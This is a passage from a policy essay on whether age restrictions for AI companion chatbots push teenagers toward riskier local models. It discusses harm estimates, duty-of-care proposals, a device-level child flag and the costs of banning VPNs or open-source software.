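If 30% of users stay and 5% move to a tool that is five times as risky, total harm falls to 55% of what it was. The restriction increases total harm only if the new tool is more than 14 times as risky. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured s, m or r for companions. The formula also assumes that stopping is harmless, which Do and colleagues' results put in doubt, and that staying is no worse than before, although a child whose account has a false age may get the adult version of the chatbot.

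The critics' strongest point is that the 5% can include a few children who are much worse off, even if the total falls by almost half. A suicidal 15-year-old who moves from a hosted companion to an uncensored model on a laptop loses whatever protection the host provided. That loss may be smaller than it sounds, because companion apps rarely gave crisis referrals in tests. It would be larger for a teenager leaving a general-purpose chatbot, since those gave referrals far more often.

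This is a reason for hosted apps to keep features that make children want to stay. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* said that many teenagers use these apps for comfort and creativity and not mainly for sexual content. Other users in the study wanted platforms to block sexual material and set sensible limits without taking away emotional and creative support. Such restrictions would give fewer teenagers a reason to look for a local model, though those who want romance would still have one.

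Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, accepts that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer protections, often without their parents' knowledge. It concludes that Congress should impose a duty of care on developers and deployers, so that the safeguards don't depend on which company a child chooses. This would narrow the differences between hosted services but do less about a model that a teenager downloads from an anonymous account.

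In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes both age checks for all users and bans on chatbots for minors. Ambrose prefers an optional "child flag" that parents set once on a device and that apps and websites serving age-restricted content would have to respect. Because the flag stays on the phone, an offline app could read it as easily as a hosted one, so this is one of the few proposals that would suit both. The flag has the same weaknesses as California's age signal.

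The remaining way to reduce displacement is to block the alternatives, which would burden everyone. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of methods for checking age, warns that governments trying to make age limits effective may be tempted to ban VPNs or prevent people from installing open-source software. Many employees use VPNs to connect to their company's network, and open-source programs run on many computers that no child uses. For local companions, such a policy would mean controlling what adults may install on their own machines to stop a group of teenagers that, on present evidence, is probably small.
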